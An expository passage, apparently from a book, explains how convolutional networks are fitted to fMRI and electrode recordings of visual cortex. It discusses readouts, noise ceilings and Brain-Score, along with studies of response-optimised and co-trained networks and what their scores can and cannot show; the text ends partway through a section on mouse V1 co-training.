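# Training deep networks on brain recordings: does a better fit mean a shared computation?

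## How networks are used to predict brain activity

A neurally fitted network is an artificial neural network whose weights researchers have adjusted using brain recordings. In vision research, the recordings come from people, monkeys or mice looking at images. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could partly predict how visual cortex responds to a picture from the activity the same picture produces in a network trained only to name objects. This led them to adjust the weights to improve the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the adjustment makes a network work more like a brain or only makes it better at reproducing measurements, and the disagreement depends on how they make and score the predictions.

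### Convolutional networks and the ventral stream

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional networks (CNNs). A CNN receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then sets negative sums to zero, producing a feature map that shows where in the image the pattern occurs. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, so a slight shift of the pattern makes little difference. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and so responds to combinations of patterns. After several rounds of this, the last layer has one unit for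 each image category. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells, which respond to a bar of light at a particular angle and position, and "complex" cells, which still respond if the bar moves slightly. In 1980 Fukushima built a model that imitated the two cell types in alternating layers. CNNs became popular in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN, far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

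In primates, the corresponding biological system is the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that supports object recognition and runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges. A simple classifier can identify an object from the activity of a population of IT neurons, despite large changes in the object's size, position and pose. V4 is somewhere in between. CNNs show a similar progression, with deeper units covering more of the image and responding to more complex features. Lindsay points out, though, that engineers built in many of these parallels, so they are not evidence that a CNN computes as the visual system does. That evidence has to come from matches that nobody designed. Lindsay also notes that a standard CNN, in which signals travel only forward, is a candidate model of only the earliest phase of vision,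 before feedback within the brain has time to act.

### What the recordings measure

Electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) set the pattern for much later work. The researchers implanted electrode arrays in two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each site picked up spikes from a single neuron or a small group. The monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. Averaging the counts over repeated showings gives one number per site per image.

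Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, not spikes. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, more oxygenated blood flows to the patch over the next few seconds. The scanner records this change in voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain very many neurons. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, by Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, describes the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which appears more often in this literature than any other dataset. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, during 30 to 40 scanning sessions spread over a year. The voxels measured 1.8 millimetres on a side. A new trial began every four seconds, before the blood response to the previous one had died away, so Allen and colleagues had to separate the overlapping responses statistically,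 which means that a voxel's "response" to an image is already an estimate.

fMRI covers the whole brain and is safe for people, whereas electrodes can resolve individual milliseconds and small groups of cells but record from only a few hundred or a thousand sites. An fMRI voxel also sums activity across its neurons, so many different patterns of firing could produce the same value. Matching voxels therefore constrains a network less, per neuron, than matching spikes does.

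### From images to a score

An encoding model consists of a network and a readout, which maps the network's internal activity to the measured brain responses. To build one, researchers record responses to a set of images and set some of the images aside for testing. With the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), they commonly fit each participant's model on the roughly 9,000 images that only that participant saw, and test it on another 1,000 that were shared among all eight participants. They then run the same images through the network and record the activity of one layer, which gives a long list of numbers for each image, called its features.

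The readout predicts the response of a voxel or neuron as a weighted sum of those features. The usual way of finding the weights is ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the measured response to image *i*, xᵢ is the list of features for that image, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. The problem has an exact solution,

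w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

in which X stacks the features of all the training images, one row per image, and I is the identity matrix.

The second term is needed because features usually outnumber images. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, each stimulus had about 78,000 features, while even NSD has only some 10,000 images per person. When there are more weights than images, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict responses to new images poorly. The penalty favours small weights spread over many features. To set its strength, α, researchers fit the readout on part of the training images with a range of values and keep the value that best predicts responses to the rest.

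Researchers often use the training images to choose the layer as well. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) fitted a readout to every candidate layer and assigned to each brain area the layer that predicted it best within the training images. They then scored the predictions on the test images using the Pearson correlation, *r*, between predicted and measured responses. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation. "Neural predictivity" refers to this score, usually after one more step.

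That step corrects for noise. Recorded responses to the same image differ between viewings because of head movement, heartbeat, the electronics, or real fluctuation in what the neurons do. A model that receives only the image cannot predict this variation. The best possible model would output the average response to each image over endless repetitions, and its correlation with the actual data is the noise ceiling. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the ceiling as the square root of the share of response variance that the image accounts for. It also gives the common method for estimating the ceiling, which is to split the repetitions of each image into two halves, average each half, correlate the averages across images, and convert the resulting correlation *h* into a ceiling of √(2h/(1+h)).

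If the two halves of a voxel's data correlate at 0.22, the image accounts for 2 × 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.36, or 36%, of the variance in the averaged responses. Allen and colleagues give 36% as the typical figure for visual cortex in NSD. The ceiling is then √0.36, or 0.60. An encoding model that predicts the voxel at r = 0.45 scores 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 after dividing by the ceiling. Some researchers square this ratio and report that the model explains 56% of the explainable variance. Without any correction, the same model explains 20% of the variance. All three numbers describe the same fit, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

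The ceiling reflects the measurement more than the brain. Three presentations cannot be split into equal halves, so studies using NSD compute the ceiling from a voxel's signal-to-noise ratio instead. For an image shown *n* times, the formula in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) reduces to SNR² / (SNR² + 1/n). A voxel with a ceiling of 36% after three presentations would reach 69% after twelve, with no change in the person or the model. The estimates also become unreliable when responses to the same image are barely consistent, and a corrected score can then exceed 1. A ceiling computed from one person's repeated responses also does not measure how well one brain predicts another. According to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), the similarity between brains is typically lower than that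 ceiling.

Using linear readouts, Gokce and colleagues report noise-corrected correlations of 0.80 for electrode recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT, 0.69 for NSD, and 0.46 for another human fMRI dataset. Their linear readouts contained 230 million weights on average. When they replaced the linear readout for NSD with a more flexible one that shared parameters across participants, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72, although the network had not changed. Of the methods they compared for raising scores, fitting the readout on more data helped most. A score therefore depends on both the network and the readout, so a higher score does not by itself show that anything inside the network has become more brain-like.

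### The 2014 result and Brain-Score

Before 2014, models predicted the responses of neurons fairly well in V1 but not in V4 or IT. Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small CNNs and measured how well each could sort objects into eight categories and how well it predicted the team's IT recordings. Networks that were better at the task also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks that a search procedure had selected for task performance.

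They then searched for a much stronger network, using images of objects that did not appear in the test. The best network they found had four layers. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly double the best earlier model and equivalent to a corrected correlation of about 0.70. The layer below predicted 51.7% at the typical V4 site. The researchers built the network without brain data, which they used only to fit the final linear weights. To check whether knowing the categories was enough to match these results, they tested a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4.

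In the same paper, Yamins and colleagues made an early attempt to use brain data in designing the network itself. They selected a batch of 1,876 networks for how well they predicted IT. The best of the networks selected for the task predicted IT just as well as these did, but selecting for IT did not yield networks equally good at the task. This is limited evidence about neural fitting, because the search adjusted only 57 design parameters, such as the number of layers and the range from which filter weights were drawn at random. It had far less freedom than modern training, which sets every weight.

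In 2018, *Brain-Score*, by Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for comparing how brain-like networks are. It used responses from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT to 2,560 images, each shown about 50 times. The score averaged how well a network predicted V4 responses, how well it predicted IT responses, and how closely it agreed with people on which images are hard to recognise. An accurate network could still score poorly, because the behavioural part rewarded networks for matching people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Among the most accurate networks, better classification no longer went with a better score, which became one of the arguments for training on brain data.

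The platform has since grown, and MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page describes comparisons of vision and language models with brain activity and human behaviour across dozens of experimental datasets. Readers still need to check how a score is calculated. The example output in Brain-Score's code repository lists a raw correlation of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. The final score is the square of the ratio of the first two figures, which is 0.28 before squaring.

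### How far brain data reach into the network

In all the work described so far, apart from that one batch in 2014, researchers froze the network first and used brain recordings only to fit the readout. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this measuring alignment, and distinguishes it from increasing alignment, where at least one of the two systems changes to become more like the other.

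One way to improve the fit is to train a network on brain recordings as well as an image task. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network, partly or wholly on brain data. Co-training trains a network on both goals at once, typically by minimising a weighted sum of two errors, one for wrong labels and one for mismatch with the brain. The two methods overlap in practice, since one can fine-tune a network on such a sum. If almost all the weight is on the label error, the recordings hardly affect the network, but if almost all of it is on the brain error, the network may lose its ability to classify images.

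The more radical approach is to drop the image task and train a response-optimised network, which starts from random weights and learns only to predict brain responses. Allen and colleagues trained such networks on NSD and found that they predicted brain activity more accurately than leading computer-vision models. These networks are also scientifically attractive because training them does not require assuming that the visual system exists to name objects. Any organisation that appears inside them must therefore come from the recordings, the images and the architecture.

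The more of a network is trained on brain recordings, the less a good prediction proves. If a network is trained only to recognise objects and then frozen, its features are learned without any data from inferior temporal cortex (IT), so a good prediction of IT responses reveals something about what learning to recognise objects produces. This inference is weaker when the recordings have also shaped the features, because the training aimed for a match. Success on held-out images still rules out memorisation, but evidence of a shared computation has to come from something the training did not target.

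### Three claims a high score may support

The most modest claim is that the network predicts brain activity. A high score on held-out images shows this directly for images and brains like those tested. Prediction may be enough for some purposes, such as designing images that activate a chosen group of neurons.

Predicting brain activity does not guarantee the stronger claim that a network represents images as the brain does, because the readout can use only part of a layer's activity and ignore the rest. A network could predict every voxel in an area and still make many distinctions that the area does not. Representational similarity is a more direct comparison, though it also has weaknesses. Researchers measure how differently the network responds to the two images in every pair, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, whose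 2014 work Lindsay reviews, used this method and found that the later layers of AlexNet matched human higher visual areas and monkey IT better than earlier models had. Yamins and colleagues also reported a close match to IT, near the noise ceiling, but this is weaker evidence about the network's own representation because they computed it on the network's predictions of the neurons, after the readout had reweighted its features.

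The strongest claim is that the network computes as the brain does, reaching its responses through similar intermediate steps and a similar internal organisation. Two calculators can agree on every product even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up a table, so their answers alone can't show which method each one uses. Lindsay makes the same distinction between a functional model, which only has to match outputs, and a mechanistic model, whose parts should correspond to parts of the real system.

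Schrimpf and colleagues built their benchmark on the expectation that the networks most functionally similar to the brain would "contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". In a later article, *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues treated each network as a hypothesis about mechanism that many experiments together could refute. They required modellers to commit in advance to which layer stands for which brain area. Gokce and colleagues, including Schrimpf, wrote in 2026 that "improved predictivity alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence". This is compatible with the benchmark's original expectation, because better-scoring networks could generally have more brain-like mechanisms even if a score doesn't prove it in any given case. Inferring a mechanism from a score also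 requires the testable assumption that few other mechanisms would have scored as well. The following chapters examine how far the evidence from networks fitted to brain data supports each of the three claims.

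## Training a network from scratch on fMRI responses

Response-optimised networks learn from brain recordings alone. Early on, this seemed a poor way to model the higher visual areas. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) credit Yamins and colleagues with showing that a network trained only to classify objects matched neurons better than one trained end to end to predict them. The 2014 search by Yamins and colleagues only partly supports this, because optimising for classification and optimising for neural prediction did equally well on inferior temporal cortex (IT), and the search adjusted only design parameters.

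A lack of data was probably a large part of the problem, since a network with millions of adjustable weights can easily fit the noise in responses to a few thousand images. Training from scratch has worked on simpler systems. Linsley and colleagues cite networks trained this way that predict the responses of cells in the salamander retina and neurons in the early visual cortex of mice.

Human fMRI also gave a more favourable result. In *End-to-end neural system identification with neural information flow*, Seeliger, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the brain activity of one man who watched almost 23 hours of *Doctor Who* in a scanner. Each stage of the network represented one brain area and had to predict the activity of that area's voxels. The V1 stage fed V2 and then V3, which fed both the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, and MT, which responds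 to motion. The V1 stage learned filters for edges at different angles, much like those of real V1 neurons, although the network was not explicitly trained to detect edges.

Seeliger and colleagues also compared two versions of a network designed to recognise actions in video, one trained on action recognition and the other on the brain data alone. Features from the brain-trained version predicted the voxels slightly better, but the result came from one person, and the researchers chose the best layer for each voxel on the test data, which inflates both scores. Cadena and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in macaque V1, where pretrained features had a slight advantage.

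In the same study, Seeliger and colleagues trained their model five times and compared the V1 filters. Two runs could produce nearly identical filters with different weights across the voxels. The recordings therefore did not fully determine how the model assigned features to voxels, even with the architecture and data fixed, which is an early reason for caution about what such a network contains.

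The Natural Scenes Dataset made it practical to train such networks for higher visual areas, because pooling data across its participants gives far more images than any one person could view. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026; first preprint 2022) is the most detailed study of what such networks learn about these areas.

### One core for several brains

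Khosla and Wehbe chose four regions that earlier experiments had linked to particular categories: the FFA for faces, the extrastriate body area (EBA) for bodies, the visual word form area (VWFA) for written words, and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC) for places. They trained a separate network for each region on the responses of four NSD participants. They used about 35,000 images for training, another 2,000 to decide when to stop training, and the 1,000 shared images for testing.

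Each network has two parts. The core is a CNN, shared across all four people, that turns the image into feature maps. The readout predicts each voxel from those maps, with separate weights for every voxel in every person. *V1T* (2023) traces this division to work by Klindt and colleagues in 2017, and the design became the usual one for models of mouse neurons. Sharing the core assumes that a region in one brain draws on the same features as its counterpart in another, and that only the weighting differs.

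Training minimises the squared error over all the voxels, but with a complication. Any given training image has responses from only one of the four people. Khosla and Wehbe therefore used a masked loss:

L = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵥ mᵢₛ (r̂ₛᵥ(i) − rₛᵥ(i))²

Here rₛᵥ(i) is the measured response of voxel *v* in person *s* to image *i*, and r̂ₛᵥ(i) is the network's prediction. The mask mᵢₛ equals 1 if person *s* saw image *i* and 0 otherwise, so missing responses contribute nothing to the error. The shared core still learns from all 35,000 images, although each person saw only about a quarter of them.

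The core has eight convolutional layers, grouped in four blocks. It is rotation-equivariant, so rotating the image rotates the feature maps in a predictable way. It applies each learned filter at eight orientations, 45 degrees apart. One filter can therefore detect both horizontal and vertical edges, for which an ordinary CNN has to learn separate filters. With 48 filters per layer and eight orientations, each layer produces 384 feature maps. Khosla and Wehbe took the idea partly from early visual cortex, where groups of neurons seem to detect the same edges and curves at many angles. They built this resemblance into the network, so it was not learned from the brain data.

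### Splitting "where" from "what"

The last layer of the core outputs 384 feature maps, each a grid of 28 × 28 positions. An ordinary linear readout would need one weight for every feature at every position, or 384 × 784 = 301,056 weights per voxel. With fewer than 9,000 training images per person, each voxel would have over 30 times as many weights as measurements.

A factorised readout avoids this by giving each voxel two short lists of weights. One is a spatial map, sᵥ(p), which sets how much each position *p* in the image matters to the voxel. The other is a feature vector, fᵥ(k), which sets how much each feature *k* matters. The predicted response is

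r̂ᵥ = bᵥ + Σₚ Σₖ sᵥ(p) fᵥ(k) A(k, p)

where A(k, p) is the activity of feature *k* at position *p*, and bᵥ is a constant. The voxel now needs 784 + 384 = 1,168 weights, about 260 times fewer. Khosla and Wehbe also kept the spatial weights from going negative and fixed their overall size, so the spatial map can be read as the part of the scene that drives the voxel.

The factorised readout needs fewer weights because it assumes that a voxel responds to the same features everywhere within its part of the visual field. If a voxel contained one group of neurons that preferred faces on the left and another that preferred buildings on the right, one pair of lists could not describe it. The assumption seems close enough for most voxels. Khosla and Wehbe found that the factorised readout improved predictions from their task-optimised comparison network too.

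It is not always the best choice, however. When Gokce and colleagues compared readouts on already trained networks, a factorised low-rank readout, which saves weights in a similar way, did worse than both a full linear readout and a more flexible one that can weight different parts of the image. The flexible readout also did better on all six datasets when part of it was shared across people. This supports the idea that different brains share much of the route from image to response.

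### Prediction, and transfer to new people

On the test images, predictions for the typical voxel reached a correlation of about 65% of its noise ceiling, and half of the voxels fell between 52% and 77%. The networks therefore explained about 42% of the explainable variance in the typical voxel (0.65 squared).

Khosla and Wehbe compared the brain-trained network with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the same kind of readout. They found no significant difference between the two in any of the four regions, although the VWFA came close to their threshold (p = 0.014 against a cut-off of 0.01). Both networks predicted far better than a model based only on which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each image, so neither can have been relying only on object labels.

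Parity with AlexNet is impressive mainly because the response-optimised networks were trained on about 35,000 photographs without labels, while AlexNet had over a million labelled ones. But many later networks recognise objects much more accurately than AlexNet. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally predict brain responses better, though the gains shrink at high accuracy, so a stronger classifier would probably have been harder to match. The comparison does overturn the early impression that end-to-end fitting must do worse in higher visual areas, but it doesn't show which approach is better at its best.

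The networks differed more clearly when Khosla and Wehbe tested them on the other four NSD participants. They froze each core and trained only new readouts, on 100 to 4,500 images. In the FFA, EBA and RSC, the response-optimised networks reached more than 78% of their final performance with 100 images. AlexNet reached 60 to 67%, and the model based on object labels reached 50 to 65%. In the FFA and EBA, AlexNet needed 500 images to match what the response-optimised network achieved with 200.

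The likely reason is that AlexNet's features have to separate a thousand categories, so many of the features are irrelevant to any one brain region, and a new readout has to learn which to ignore. A core trained on the FFA has already lost much of what the FFA does not use, so the readout has less to learn from a new person's data. The result also shows that the core did not merely capture quirks of the first four brains.

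However, the test isn't a fair comparison of two theories of vision. The response-optimised core had already been trained on tens of thousands of responses from the same region, recorded in the same scanner with the same kinds of photographs, while AlexNet hadn't been trained on any. The faster transfer shows that people share much of the relevant feature space, but it doesn't show how the brain computes those features.

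### Dissecting the predicted voxels

Khosla and Wehbe used prediction only to validate their networks, and then examined what the networks had learned. Their main tool was network dissection, which Bau and colleagues developed to find what individual units in a network respond to. The factorised readout allowed them to apply it to voxels. They discarded a voxel's spatial map and applied its feature vector at every position, which produced a map of where in an image the voxel's preferred features occur. They kept only the strongest 1% of values and compared the highlighted area with the outlines of labelled objects, object parts and materials.

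The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

M is the set of highlighted pixels and L is the set of pixels with a given label. If the highlighted patch and a person's head each cover 90 pixels and overlap in 20, the IoU is 20/160, or 0.125. Khosla and Wehbe averaged the IoU over 36,500 photographs that the participants had never seen, and counted a voxel as a detector for a concept if its average IoU for that concept exceeded 0.04. The labels came from another network, trained to outline objects and their parts.

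"Head" was the leading concept in the FFA network, with a median IoU of 0.125 and some voxels reaching 0.20. The image collection had no separate label for faces. AlexNet's best head detector scored 0.15, and the median among its head detectors was 0.08. The VWFA network responded most to signboards, the EBA network to people, and the RSC network to windows, walls and buildings. Networks with the same architecture but random weights matched only concepts such as sky and grass, probably through simple cues like colour. The selectivity in the trained networks therefore came from the brain data.

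Measurements not used in training offer one check on how much of this belongs to the brain. NSD includes a separate localiser experiment, in which participants viewed isolated grey images of faces, bodies, words and other categories. In the EBA and VWFA, voxels whose models scored high for "head" also tended to respond strongly to faces in the localiser, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. The networks had therefore learned real differences among voxels from responses to cluttered photographs.

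The more specific claim, that the face in a crowded scene is the part that drives a given FFA voxel, rests on the model, because nobody recorded the voxel's response to that part of the picture by itself. Khosla and Wehbe also generated images by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase a voxel's predicted response. The FFA networks produced face-like arrangements of circles, and the VWFA networks produced strokes resembling letters. All the brain data came from NSD, so no participant saw these images, and their effect on the voxels is a prediction that a later scan could test.

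Even if every such prediction held, dissection would describe only which patterns the network's outputs respond to. Khosla and Wehbe dissected the predicted voxels at the end of the network and left the eight layers before them unexamined. Their training also did not tie any of these layers to V1, V2 or V4, whereas Seeliger and colleagues had tied their network's early stages to those areas. The FFA network could therefore be an excellent model of what excites the FFA while computing its predictions by steps that no brain area carries out.

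To test whether the approach would find the same categories without preselected regions, Khosla and Wehbe trained one network on 28,910 voxels from across the higher ventral stream. It reached about 59% of the noise ceiling. Dissection again found units for heads, signboards and skin, and also found units for food, a category other recent studies had reported. A few units matched sky or windows, but none matched cars, chairs or the many other concepts available. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that researchers may already have identified all the major categories this part of cortex is selective for.

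This absence is weaker evidence than the positive findings. NSD might contain too few examples of some category, and a voxel averages over so many neurons that it could hide a small selective group. Dissection also examines voxels one at a time, so it would miss a category that the brain represents by a pattern across many voxels. Khosla and Wehbe acknowledge all three possibilities.

### Training without faces

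The study's title comes from an experiment on what category selectivity consists of. The FFA might be a face detector whose response depends only on whether a face is present. Its responses to other images would then contain no information about what faces look like, and a network trained on those images alone could not learn to prefer faces. Alternatively, the FFA might respond to general visual patterns that are abundant in faces but also present, to a lesser degree, in other objects. A network could then learn these patterns without ever seeing a face.

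Khosla and Wehbe removed every photograph labelled as containing a person, leaving 17,325 training images, and trained new networks for the FFA and EBA. The FFA network was still selective for heads, with 1,935 head-selective voxels compared with 2,192 after training on the full image set. Its median IoU fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, which the loss of data could partly explain, since removing the photographs of people halved the training set. The network remained selective for heads when they also removed all images of animals, leaving 12,559 images.

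More importantly, the networks could still predict brain responses to photographs with people in them. Accuracy did not drop sharply, and the FFA network predicted responses to held-out images with faces slightly better than responses to those without, even though it had never encountered that kind of image before.

We learn more about the brain itself from this analysis than from any other in the study. The FFA's responses to non-face images vary systematically, and this variation largely predicts its responses to faces. That is hard to reconcile with the FFA being a pure face detector, whichever network is used to establish it. Vinken and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using networks trained on objects, but those networks had seen faces during training. This analysis avoids that objection by removing people from the training images.

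Identifying the patterns involved requires more trust in the model. Images generated from the deprived FFA network contained concentric circles, and earlier experiments had found that concentric gratings strongly activate the FFA. That agreement makes it credible that the FFA uses circles, but it doesn't show how the FFA combines them with anything else.

As Khosla and Wehbe point out, the experiment also has no direct bearing on whether a child needs to see faces to develop a face area. Although the network had never been shown a face, it was trained on the responses of people who had seen faces all their lives. The result concerns the information available in adult brain responses and leaves open how a brain acquires its selectivity.

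### Identifying faces from predicted responses

A region can respond to all faces without distinguishing one from another. To test whether the networks captured finer distinctions, Khosla and Wehbe fed them images from four new tasks and trained linear classifiers on the predicted responses. They used the 512 best-predicted voxels in each region, so that larger regions had no advantage.

On photographs of 20 celebrities, identification was 85% correct with the FFA network, 79 to 80% with the networks for the other three regions, and 78% with a network trained on ImageNet. A network trained to recognise faces reached 96%. The VWFA network did best at identifying letters, though by small margins. The RSC network did best among the four at classifying room layouts and equalled the ImageNet network. The EBA network classified yoga poses as well as or better than the other three, but less well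 than the ImageNet network.

The comparison between regions is well controlled because all four networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, and only the brain responses differed. An advantage for the FFA network on faces must therefore come from something in the FFA's responses. Comparisons between task-optimised networks are usually less well controlled because the networks differ in their training images as well as their tasks.

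The experiment shows that fitting the FFA preserves or strengthens features useful for recognising individuals, but it does not show that the FFA itself identifies people. The classifiers worked on predicted responses, which contain no measurement noise. Two faces might produce a consistent difference in the network's output that would be too small to detect in a scan and of no use to the rest of the brain. The other regions' networks also came within six percentage points of the FFA network, so most of the information needed to tell these faces apart was not specific to the FFA. Showing that the brain uses these features to recognise people would take evidence from behaviour or from interfering with the region.

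### Depth, surfaces and the choice of labels

The same approach can look for properties other than object categories. In *Brain Dissection* (NeurIPS 2023), Sarch, Tarr and colleagues built on the 2022 preprint. They trained networks on data from all eight NSD participants, using 68,400 images and a separate core for each small subdivision of higher visual cortex. They then replaced the object outlines with maps of spatial properties that other networks had estimated from each photograph. For depth, they took the median distance inside a voxel's highlighted area and averaged it over many images. A voxel with a high average responds mostly to distant parts of scenes.

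Areas on the outer side of the ventral stream and in the neighbouring lateral cortex preferred near, rounded surfaces facing the viewer, while areas towards the middle of the brain preferred distant ones. Sarch and colleagues also found differences among three scene-responsive regions. RSC preferred far distances, outdoor elements and upright surfaces to the left or right, such as walls. The occipital place area and the parahippocampal place area preferred nearer scenes and upward-facing surfaces, such as floors and tabletops. The researchers suggest that RSC supports navigation over longer distances, while the other two regions represent nearby space. A transformer gave consistent results for the scene regions, so the pattern there is not specific to CNNs.

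People in the photographs tend to be close to the camera and facing it, and their bodies are rounded. A voxel that responds to bodies will therefore appear tuned to nearness, curvature and camera-facing surfaces even if it is insensitive to all three. Sarch and colleagues list these correlations among their limitations, along with errors in the estimated depth maps. Dissecting the network more carefully would not separate the explanations, because the network learned from images with the same correlations. Separating them would require new recordings with images that vary depth while keeping the objects the same.

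The two studies also describe RSC differently. Khosla and Wehbe found window detectors and linked them to navigating indoor scenes, whereas Sarch and colleagues found a preference for trees, buildings and sky. The descriptions may be compatible, since windows also appear on the outside of distant buildings. But the studies divided the cortex differently and used different object labels, and dissection can only return a concept that someone has labelled. "Window" may be the best match among the available labels and still be a poor description of what the voxels respond to.

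Mapping selectivity in this way doesn't require a network trained on the brain. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) describes a method that keeps a pretrained network frozen and fits only an encoder on top of it to each person's NSD responses. The resulting maps of what drives each voxel also agree well with the known category-selective regions. When networks trained so differently lead to similar maps, the maps are more likely to reflect the cortex than any one model. But the agreement also means that a correct map can't show which network, if any, computes its responses by the same steps as the brain.

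## Adding a brain-matching goal to image classifiers

The networks in the previous chapter learned from brain responses alone. Other researchers have trained networks both to recognise objects and to match brain responses, mainly to make them more robust. A CNN that classifies clean photographs accurately can fail when a picture is noisy or blurred, or after an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the pixels chosen to make the network err. People hardly notice many of these changes, so a network with more brain-like internal responses might make fewer such errors. Several studies have found that it does.

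If training a network to match brain activity makes it more robust, the gain shows that the network has picked up something about how the brain sees only if a target containing no brain data would not have produced the same gain. Control experiments with such targets are needed to test this.

In an early study, *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018) used brain data to train an image classifier without changing the CNN that supplied its features. The fMRI data came from one person viewing 1,386 photographs. They first trained a classifier to tell, from the voxels of higher visual regions, whether the person was looking at, for example, an animal. The classifier's confidence about each photograph became a weight, *c*. They then trained a second classifier on features of the photographs, and multiplied its penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer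 by 1 + *c*. Mistakes on photographs that had evoked a typical "animal" response therefore received a larger penalty. Once trained, the second classifier needed only the image, with no brain data.

Accuracy rose for all four categories tested (people, animals, buildings and foods). The gains were large with hand-designed edge features and smaller with features from AlexNet, perhaps because AlexNet's features already contained some of the information in the brain data. The brain data affected only how much each example counted in training the final classifier. AlexNet's filters did not change, so the study could not show whether brain data would improve them.

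### Two forms of the brain-matching loss

Co-training lets the recordings change the filters. The network minimises

L = L_task + α L_brain

where α sets the weight of the mismatch with the brain, L_brain, against the classification error, L_task. The two terms can use different images. In a typical training step, the network processes a batch of labelled photographs to obtain the first term and a batch of images from the neuroscience experiment to obtain the second, and then adjusts its weights to reduce the sum. *Monkey upload*, a study of aligning a network with the brain at several stages, describes the reasoning behind this as the neural co-training hypothesis: learning to predict neural responses alongside another task could bias a network towards useful and robust representations.

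One form of L_brain matches representational similarity. It penalises the difference between how similar two images' activity patterns are in a network layer and how similar they are in the recorded neurons. The other form matches responses. Researchers attach a readout to a layer to predict each neuron's response, then penalise the difference between the predicted and measured responses. Training to reduce this error changes both the readout and the layers beneath it.

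Response matching does not constrain changes that the readout can undo. Suppose a layer has two features, A and B, and the readout uses both to predict the neurons. If training makes A ten times larger and the readout's weights on A ten times smaller, every prediction stays the same. But A now dominates comparisons between images, so two images that differ mainly in A become much less alike within the network. A similarity loss would penalise this change. Response matching also does not constrain features that the readout ignores.

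Similarity matching leaves the network free in a different way, because rotating a layer's features changes what every unit responds to but preserves all the similarities. No unit therefore has to behave like any recorded neuron. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, preferred similarity matching because they considered it the tighter constraint, for the reason illustrated by the example of A and B. But both losses constrain only the activity of the matched layer, not how earlier layers produce it or how later layers use it for classification.

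### Mouse V1 and noisy images

Li and colleagues recorded from V1 in mice, using a microscope technique that captures about 8,000 neurons at once. In each scan, a mouse viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each, and 100 of the photographs appeared ten times. From the repeats the researchers estimated how reliable each neuron was, and they scaled down the responses of unreliable ones. They then subtracted the average response to all images and compared the patterns for images *i* and *j* using the cosine similarity,

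Sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − r̄)·(rⱼ − r̄) / (‖rᵢ − r̄‖ ‖rⱼ − r̄‖)

where rᵢ is the list of scaled responses to image *i* and r̄ is the average list. The similarity is 1 when two images push the population away from its average in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

Most images had appeared only once, so these similarities were very noisy. For the repeated images, the similarity computed from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with the average over repeats. Li and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer CNN to predict the neurons' responses. The network also received the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, so that it could separate their effects from the image's. Similarities computed from the predicted responses correlated at 0.73 with the averages over repeats. The researchers averaged these cleaner similarities over eight scans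 and used them as the target for about 12 million pairs of images.

The network they co-trained was ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, which had to sort greyscale versions of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. For each pair of images the brain-matching loss was

L_brain = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^CNN) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^neural)]²

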